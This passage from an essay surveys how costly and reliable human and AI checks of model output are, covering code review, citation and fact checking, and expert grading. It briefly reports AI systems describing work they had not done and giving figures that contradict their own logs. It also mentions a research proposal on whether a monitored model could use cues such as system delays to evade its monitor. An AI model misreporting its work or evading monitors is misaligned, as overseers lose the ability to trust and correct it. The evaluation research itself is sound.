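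This help didn't extend to very hard problems. In another trial, the researchers paired solutions to programming-competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code, twice as long as students had to judge a program in an experiment on misled raters. The contractors chose correctly less often as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early version of the model made no significant difference.

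### Errors in "flawless" training data

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate trial without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

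The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped, because the higher figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Most of the tasks weren't about code. But CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in answers with top marks, and training on those marks would have rewarded the errors. Judging by the 6% figure, a second rater working alone would probably have missed many of them.

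The comparison between people and models is now mostly of historical interest. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use. Its successor could read a whole codebase and run the code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The researchers warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The fifty-minute figure is probably less outdated, at least for people who review code without such tools.

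### How often programmers accept wrong answers

Training labels often come from quicker judgments than a written critique, which shows what the reviewer noticed. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They used the free version available then, which ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Of the code errors, 48% involved faulty logic and 39% involved misusing a library or function. Only 2% were syntax errors, which are the easiest to catch because the computer usually rejects the program.

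The researchers spent about 216 hours labelling the answers, or 25 minutes per answer, even though they had an accepted human answer to compare each one with. They spent some of that time marking faults such as repetition, sentence by sentence. The two labellers agreed only moderately at first, with a Fleiss's kappa (a chance-corrected score similar to Cohen's) of 0.45, but reached 0.83 after several rounds of revising their definitions.

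Kabir and colleagues then gave twelve programmers, eleven of them students, twenty minutes to judge answers to up to eight of the questions. Each question came with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow. They finished about five questions on average, spending four minutes on each pair of answers.

Participants overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and preferred its answer to the human one 35% of the time. When the researchers asked why they had preferred wrong answers, participants mentioned that the answers were comprehensive and well expressed. With only twelve participants and five faulty ChatGPT answers, 39% is a rough estimate. But a reward model trained on these preferences would sometimes have learned to favour wrong answers that were well written.

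A larger experiment found that programmers missed even more errors when they had only a line or two to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions. Each came with an assertion, a statement about the function's result that a computer can check automatically. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, described the function correctly.

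In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion should avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers. If the list is [2, 2], the function correctly returns true, but the assertion fails. To catch the mistake, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated number, just as a reviewer of the booking program has to think of a booking that surrounds another.

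Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they were no better than guessing at catching errors. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

Plain-English explanations didn't improve participants' accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). A buyer would therefore have learned little from raters' confidence about which labels were wrong.

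Suppose a programmer with these error rates reviews 100 assertions, of which 80 are correct. They approve 59 of the correct assertions and 10 of the wrong ones. About 15% of the approved assertions are wrong, compared with 20% before the review, but the programmer has also rejected 21 correct ones.

Longer code may be harder to judge correctly. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code change. Developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code made no statistically clear difference, so the extra care people report in surveys may not always affect their decisions.

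People with little training have more basic difficulties. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 32 beginners read code written by a language model and tried to predict its output. Half reported finding code that they thought was wrong but whose output they couldn't work out. They also often seemed to assume that the code was correct. A rater with no programming experience would presumably struggle more.

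### Experts reviewing code that passed its tests

Projects that share their code publicly rely on maintainers, experienced programmers who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three Python projects. The changes were meant to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that uses tests to grade solutions. Most of the changes had passed the tests, but METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of those that passed.

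Some of these rejections were for untidy code or ignoring a project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The result shows that an expert may find faults that tests miss. It doesn't show how often maintainers would reject the work of current models, because the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback.

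The maintainers' own verdicts varied too. METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them this, and they approved only 68%. METR's estimate for the AI-written changes allows for this by treating 68% as a perfect score.

METR attributes part of the gap to personal judgment, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. The maintainers also had to work without the automated tools they would normally use. A maintainer's judgment that a change is acceptable is a less certain gold label than a check that a program gives the right output. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took but did not publish the times.

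Public records from software projects are a poor substitute for such timings. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged AI agents' pull requests faster on average than people's. But the time to merge includes time the request spent waiting for attention, so it doesn't measure reviewing effort. Pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code.

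*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents made to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a recorded review involving a person. The share that a person reviewed is probably higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. These records reflect how much reviewing people choose to do, which may be much less than they would need to do to be sure the code was right.

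### The price of a judgment on code

OpenAI's contractors spent fifty minutes on a critique, which would cost about $42 to $100 at $50 to $120 an hour. The annotator who checked Reddit comments for personal attacks needed six seconds per label, so a critique takes 500 times as long. At $16 an hour, each label would cost 2.7 cents, so a critique would cost about 1,600 to 3,750 times as much.

These ratios are upper figures because a written critique is more work than a yes-or-no label. The contractor has to look for every serious problem and explain it clearly, while a rater who only has to accept or reject the program can stop at the first serious bug. Quicker kinds of judgment cost much less:

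| Task | Time per item | Cost at $50 to $120 an hour | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers to a programming question | 4 minutes | $3.33 to $8 | 39% |
| Judge an assertion | Up to 6 minutes | $5 to $12 | 51% |
| Label every fault in a ChatGPT answer | 25 minutes | $21 to $50 | Not measured |
| Write a critique of a short program | 50 minutes | $42 to $100 | More than model critics missed |

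The six-minute figure comes from Kaufman and colleagues, whose participants each judged ten assertions in sessions of up to an hour. The six minutes include attention checks and questions about how complete each assertion was, so judging correctness alone took less time.

The two quick tasks take only 40 to 60 times as long as labelling a Reddit comment, but raters miss between 39% and 51% of errors. When the code is wrong, a $5 label from one of these tasks may be little better than a guess. None of these studies measured how long a more reliable check would take, such as one in which a programmer misses only one error in twenty.

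## Checking citations and factual claims

Unlike a programmer, who can run a function to test it, a rater who doubts a factual claim has to look for evidence outside the text. A citation at least gives the rater a place to start.

Suppose a chatbot writes that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. It cites a 2011 paper by Habel and colleagues in JAMA, a medical journal. A rater could ask four questions about this sentence, each usually more expensive to answer than the one before:

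1. Does the paper exist?
2. Does it say what the sentence says?
3. Does it fairly represent the research on the subject?
4. Is the sentence true?

A lay rater can find the paper in a minute or so by pasting its title into a search engine, and then has to open it. The paper reports that people taking the drugs had 0.83 times the risk of people who weren't, and concludes that the drugs were not associated with a higher risk. A careful lay rater could match that conclusion to the chatbot's sentence.

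A reader can't tell from the paper alone whether it represents the research fairly. The claim comes from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, which labels it as true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) re-examined it for *DeepFact* and pointed to newer studies that followed people for longer and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A lay rater would have no reason to suspect these studies existed.

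Someone who knows the newer studies still has to decide whether the sentence is true. Those studies cover cardiovascular disease more broadly, including high blood pressure, so they may not contradict a claim about serious events. The low risk in the 2011 paper might mean that the drugs are safe, or that doctors avoid prescribing them to people with weak hearts. A lay rater can check that the source exists and often that it supports the sentence, but the other two questions need someone who knows the field.

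*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health misinformation, makes a similar distinction. It argues that showing readers a citation often establishes only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't establish even that.

### Whether the source exists

Language models often invent references when they can't search the web. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of their responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but declined to answer about half the time.

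Some references mix real and invented details. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the others were invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, all prominent in the field. A rater who searched for the title would find a real paper and might not check the other details.

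A program can do most of this work. Topaz's team has also audited published biomedical papers, and HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that their system checked 97.1 million references. It found 4,046 fabricated ones, about one in 24,000. The true number is probably higher, because the audit skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. Lay raters paid $16 an hour and taking a minute per reference would need 1.6 million hours to do the same job, at a cost of about $26 million.

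The share of biomedical papers that cited a nonexistent paper rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

People still have to review what the program flags. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes a later audit of science and engineering papers, in which the team's program checked 21.6 million references and flagged 1,135. Two experts reviewed 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated, so about one in seven was not confirmed. But the program reduced the number of references people would have to review by hand from 21.6 million to 1,135.

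Experts can easily do this check, but they often don't. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The AI-detection company GPTZero found the citations by scanning 4,841 accepted papers with software and having people verify what it flagged. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

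The NeurIPS reviewers probably never looked up the references. Checking fifty references at a minute each would take most of an hour, and only about one NeurIPS paper in ninety contained an invented reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that scientific papers gained at least 146,932 invented citations in 2025 and that journals and preprint moderators catch only a fraction of them.

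### Whether the source supports the sentence

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) paid 34 crowd workers to check answers that four search engines wrote, with citations, in early 2023. The workers first had to pass a test on five sample answers, and the researchers gave them individual feedback. For each answer, the workers rated how fluent and useful it was, then judged whether the cited pages fully supported each sentence and whether each citation supported the sentence it was attached to.

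Liu and colleagues paid workers $1.00 to judge each answer with citations, which took about four minutes. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. When three workers judged the same answer, any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time. The researchers had no gold labels, so they couldn't measure how often the workers were right.

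The workers found the engines with more accurate citations less useful. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate (63.6%) and the highest rating. The correlation was −0.96, but across only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from a source makes citations accurate but answers less relevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The sources supported these sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question.

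Matching statements to sources takes more work when an answer lists its sources at the end. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked every statement in an answer against every source it cited. An answer with thirty statements and ten sources would have 300 such pairs. Their 1,200 medical questions produced more than 40,000 pairs, too many for doctors to read, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge them and asked three doctors to judge 284 of them. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time.

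In that study, web search largely stopped GPT-4 from inventing links, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement.

Newer models are fairly good at checking answers against sources when they have the right passages. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave three models answers that repeated a planted falsehood, along with the original passages. The models flagged 78% to 91% of these answers, depending on which model wrote the answer and which judged it.

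Checking a claim against even a short abstract sometimes takes a specialist. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study it relies on found no convincing link between the gene's *common* variants and breast cancer. But it also found a rare mutation in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of other women, and other research treats such mutations as a risk. A rater needs to know some genetics to see how much the missing word "common" matters. Huang and colleagues examined 29 claims on which their automatic checker disagreed with SciFact, and concluded that the evidence didn't justify SciFact's label for 12 of them.

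### Splitting a biography into facts

A sentence can be partly true, which makes a single verdict on it hard to interpret. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a chosen source supports.

One sentence in a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia listed three television shows she had appeared in and gave one show's full name. The sentence was split into eight facts. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance on the first show, but did not support her appearances on the other two. Checkers set aside the remaining two facts, which were only that those two programmes were TV shows.

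The researchers had three systems write biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into individual facts, and people corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test then compared each fact with Wikipedia. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, and checking each biography cost about $4.

| System | Facts per biography | Facts supported | Agreement between checkers |
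|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26 | 42.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 58.3% | 90% |
| Perplexity, with web search | 41 | 71.5% | 88% |

Checking a biography cost $4 and covered an average of 34 facts, so each fact cost about 12 cents, not much more than the 8.3 cents for labelling a TikTok comment. If the whole $4 went on wages, it paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or 17 to 28 seconds per fact.

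Rejecting a claim usually takes longer than confirming one. One sentence in Wikipedia can confirm that an actor appeared in a film. To reject the claim that Julia Faye was in *Cleopatra* (1934), a checker had to check that her page didn't mention the film and that the film's page didn't mention her. When Min and colleagues analysed 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, seven needed this kind of check. Absence from Wikipedia also doesn't prove that a claim is false. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about obscure people and found that three were true.

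The method assumes that everyone can agree whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps these assumptions. They mostly hold for biographies, but Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer, for instance, has "(inventor)" in its title even though, according to its text, someone else had invented the metal detector decades earlier. About 70% of the disagreements between checkers came from debatable cases like this, and 21% from plain mistakes.

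The assumptions are much less suitable for the ADHD claim, where studies conflict and a small difference in wording can decide the answer.

### Specialists checking research reports

Huang and colleagues studied this harder kind of claim in the long reports that AI "deep research" systems write after searching the web. They recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and education. They preferred students to professors because, in a pilot, senior researchers had often been less alert to fine details.

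Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three AI systems wrote reports answering them, and the student chose the three they felt most confident checking. The final test set contained 15 reports, so apparently only about five students took part.

The researchers picked about forty claims from each report, favouring those central to its argument or flagged as doubtful by an automatic checker. The students had to judge each claim against the wider research literature as well as its cited source. They earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

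The hidden tests were 143 of the 621 claims. Proving a technical claim correct can take hours, so the researchers used a shortcut for 120 of them. They took a real sentence from a report and changed it to introduce an error, which meant they only had to confirm that the change made it wrong. They modelled the errors on ones that AI systems had made in the pilot:

- A sentence about antibiotic resistance swapped the findings of two papers, so that each received credit for the other's result.
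- A sentence estimating that one in 1,000 bacterial cells carried a resistance gene now gave one in 300.
- A study of 245 Duolingo learners had found that perseverance was among several factors linked to listening scores. The altered sentence made it the main factor and dismissed the influence of age and motivation.

The other 23 claims were correct. The researchers chose narrow statements with explicit citations, used a language model to check that the source supported them, and then checked again themselves. About a month after the labelling ended, the students saw how the researchers had built the hidden set and agreed with 99.3% of its answers.

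Working alone, though, the students had judged only 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because most of the hidden claims were false. The students' false approval rate was therefore between 28% (33 of the 120 planted errors), if they got all 23 correct claims wrong, and 47% (56 of 120), if they got all 23 right.

The students were also highly confident in their answers. Huang and colleagues blame the difficulty of combining evidence from many sources, and fatigue over a long report. In their pilot, specialists became slower and less accurate when a report strayed even slightly from their own research. A second opinion was less useful than expected, because a second checker who knew the subject less well tended to defer to the first checker. These observations come from the pilot, and the main study didn't measure how much each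 problem contributed. The planted errors may also have been harder to spot than typical AI errors, since the researchers deliberately made them subtle.

### How auditing changed the result

The researchers then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI model checks every claim. If it disagrees with the current label, it submits a verdict with its evidence, and the expert changes the label if the new evidence is stronger than the reasons for the existing one. The students went through three rounds of this, with a stronger checker each time. They knew that both the AI's verdicts and their own could be wrong.

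Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The first round shows where the improvement came from:

| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students accepted most of the AI's good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. But they fixed none of the errors they shared with the AI, because the procedure only sends disagreements to the expert. Those errors can remain until a better checker finds them. The students also returned to the same claims several times, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

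Experts spent more than 400 hours building the benchmark of 944 claims, which is at least 25 minutes per claim, or about $13 at $30 an hour. On the test set, the first, unaided round took about two-thirds of the time. If the same was true of the whole benchmark, labels that were 60.8% accurate cost about $8 each, and raising accuracy to 90.9% cost roughly another $5 per claim in expert time, plus the cost of running the AI.

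Automatic checkers designed for simple facts do badly on these reports. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), splits an answer into atomic facts, searches Google for each one and judges it from the short extracts in the search results. On Huang and colleagues' benchmark, it judged 55.9% of the claims correctly. It recognized only 40.6% of the supported claims, because the evidence for a technical claim is rarely in one short extract.

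Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents, scored 83.4% with the same underlying model and cost $1.16 per claim. The comparison probably favours it, because the students had revised the benchmark's labels after reading the checker's arguments.

### Why longer answers cost more to check

Raters have to look outside the answer for evidence, so the time needed to check a claim depends on how hard that evidence is to find and interpret. The people checking biographies knew which website to use, and the crowd workers had links to follow. The doctoral students had to search the research literature and decide when they had read enough.

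| What the rater checks | Time | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in one search answer | 4 minutes | $1 | At least 82% agreement |
| One biography against Wikipedia | 10 to 16 minutes | $4 | 88% to 96% agreement |
| One research claim, unaided | About 17 minutes | About $8 | 60.8% accuracy |
| One research claim, after three AI-assisted audits | About 25 minutes | About $13, plus AI costs | 90.9% accuracy |

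The agreement figures look better than the accuracy figures, but they don't count mistakes that raters share.

The total cost grows with the number of claims. A research report can contain hundreds, and checking 300 at 25 minutes each would take about 125 hours and cost $3,750. The real cost might be lower, because the researchers chose claims that were more important and more doubtful than average. It could also be much higher if checkers earned $105 an hour, the average for Mercor's jobs.

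In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, chatbots answered background questions for reviews of medical research within seconds, but evaluating and fact-checking their answers took between 10 and 60 minutes per review.

Raters who compare answers for training have much less time than this. In the study of long answers described earlier, they took about seven minutes to choose between two. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers could check 15 to 25 facts in that time, but two ChatGPT biographies contain about 70.

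## Judging expert analysis

Advice can be bad even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a small manufacturer asks a chatbot whether to sue a supplier over faulty parts, and the chatbot writes a ten-page memo in favour of suing. A lay rater can check that the court cases it cites exist. A lawyer can check that they support the argument and that the memo hasn't missed a clause limiting damages. But whether the manufacturer should sue also depends on how a judge would probably see the dispute and how much the company will need that supplier next year, so two good lawyers could read the whole memo and still disagree about its advice.

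Few people can judge expert analysis, and those who can may disagree. Questions with an official answer let researchers study the shortage of qualified judges separately from disagreement among them.

### Half an hour with a search engine

For *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues wanted science questions that a clever outsider couldn't answer by searching the web. People with doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or studying for them, wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in their own fields. Another specialist answered each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a second specialist answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it, using the web freely.

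The specialists chose the official answer 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, although they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

Guessing would have scored 25%. Someone who works out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the outsiders worked out about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. The outsiders were trained researchers with plenty of time, so most raters would probably do no better. At $50 an hour, half an hour of an outsider's time costs $25, and the resulting answer is wrong about two times in three.

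The specialists were not very reliable either, like the doctoral students who judged 60.8% of research claims correctly. Some specialists admitted a clear mistake after seeing the official answer, and discounting those cases raises the specialists' score to 74%. In the remaining quarter or so, the specialist neither chose the official answer nor clearly admitted a mistake. Some of the official answers may be wrong or debatable.

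### Grading a professional's work

Writing a memo about a supplier is an open-ended task, with no list of options to choose from. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 such tasks for OpenAI. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each professional wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each task.

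For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared AI models' work with the professional's. Graders saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked them and explained why. The anonymity was imperfect because Grok's work sometimes included the model's name.

A comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, which would cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361, so judging the work cost about a quarter as much as producing it. The actual cost of judging is probably higher, because the graders were more experienced than the median worker. At $105 an hour, the average for Mercor's jobs, 109 minutes would cost $191.

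Three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at every task, which came to 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison takes an hour, testing one model costs about $94,000 at the median wage of about $47 an hour.

Reviewing also uses up most of the time that a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

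M + R + (1 − w) × H

The total time for a task is the model's time, plus the review time, plus the professional's time multiplied by the chance that the model's work is not better than the professional's. GPT-5, released in 2025, took about four and a half minutes and won 39% of comparisons. Review took 109 minutes and the professional needed 404, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked ninety times as fast as the professional, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. With a model that won 12.5% of comparisons, the process was slower than working without AI.

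This calculation assumes that the reviewer's verdict is right, but two graders who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called it a tie. Ignoring ties, coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. When the researchers showed other experts the cases GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of the new ratings put GPT-5's work ahead of the professional's.

Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement is therefore likely to fall as models improve, even if the graders are just as skilled and take just as long.

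Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts. It was faster and cheaper, and agreed with them 66% of the time. That is five points below the agreement between experts, or about a quarter lower when measured from the 50% expected by chance. The grader agreed with people less when judging OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own kind of output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that needed internet access. The researchers still recommend human graders.

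Newer AI judges also have trouble assessing quality. Inc. Russia describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra judged the results. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

About 114 of those 135 papers failed a check of scientific honesty, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. Some also gave figures that contradicted their own logs. A reviewer with the logs could confirm much of this without judging the quality of the science.

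### Choosing research worth doing

A research proposal is harder to judge than a finished report because nobody has done the work yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to judge proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field.

An AI model wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. One proposal was to test whether a monitored model could use clues such as delays in the system to evade the monitor. The project would measure how much the clues helped and identify which were worth hiding. A researcher scoring it has to guess whether the effect is real, whether the experiment would detect it, and whether it matters.

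In *TASTE*, four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

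Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than one in five. Confidence was therefore more useful here than it was for the programmers judging assertions, who were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

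The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that preference is the gold label. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate uses one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

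Scoring and discussion together took 90 hours of researchers' time, or about an hour for each pair in the test. At $105 an hour, that is about $103 per pair. Another expert would still dispute the labels nearly a quarter of the time, even with the closest calls excluded.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the gold label 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, though each score is uncertain by about ten points because there were so few pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

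When both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt, models tended to favour the one that answered it better, despite instructions not to focus on this. This explains part of the gap. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels for the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels for the 18 same-prompt pairs. Hiding the prompt raised models' scores on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points. The low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to apply the researchers' standard, and don't show that the models know less about the subject.

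### Lay ratings of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lay raters can judge supportive messages, which contain no equations or specialist vocabulary. It used 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts in communication and a group of crowd workers answered questions about the replies, such as whether a reply encouraged the person to say more. The 21 questions came from four sets of criteria, each applied to 50 of the conversations.

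The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. Across the 21 questions, the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58, while crowd workers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33. Crowd workers matched the experts well on just one question, whether a reply expressed warmth or concern.

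Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the helper replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others variously thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

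In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive in one of the four sets, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The experts never contradicted one another in this way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers gave helpers credit for good intentions, while the experts judged what the helpers wrote.

Standards other than the experts' can also be reasonable. The person with the problem is rarely a communication expert, and may take comfort from a reply that an expert would mark down. Crowd ratings could help a company that wants to know how ordinary readers react to a reply. But if the company wants a chatbot to meet the experts' criteria, lay raters would often favor replies that fail them. Anyone can read the replies in a minute or two, so the difficulty comes from the standard rather than from technical content.

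An AI model's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, higher than the crowd's, but the researchers still needed the experts' ratings to discover this.

Even the experts' agreement depended on the question. They agreed well about whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77), which they could see in the text, but much less about whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). Asking a clearer question would probably narrow that gap more than hiring more distinguished experts would.

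### When a higher fee stops helping

Disagreement doesn't always mean that a buyer has reached the limit of what money can do. Suppose one of two reports really is better, and each grader picks it with probability p, making mistakes independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For the 71% agreement in GDPval, ignoring ties, this gives a p (the chance that one grader is right) of about 82%. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time, so paying for two more opinions would make the label noticeably more accurate.

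But graders would also agree 71% of the time if neither report were better and 82% of the profession preferred one of them. A majority of three graders would pick the popular report about 92% of the time, and a majority of a hundred would pick it almost every time, even though it was no better. Because the agreement score is the same in both cases, a buyer has to find out why the experts disagree to know whether spending more would help.

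Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
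| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, confusing text and unclear prompts together account for 37% of the disagreements. The buyer could plausibly remove these causes by paying for more reading time, better-informed researchers and an editor.

Disagreements about whether a technique will work are harder to resolve, because a more expensive expert can only offer another forecast. The direct way to find out is to try the technique. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this for one part of research judgment, the design of experiments. People and models each receive a fixed problem and decide which experiments to run. An AI coder runs them, and the score depends on the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, beat the best attempts by 24 human experts and needed less than half the computing time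 to reach the same score.

TasteVal tests the choice of experiments for a given problem, while TASTE tests the choice of which project deserves funding. TasteVal's scores don't depend on whether experts like a plan, but they require carrying it out, which can take up to 40 hours on a high-end AI chip or five days of elapsed time. Many proposals would take months to carry out, and some concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

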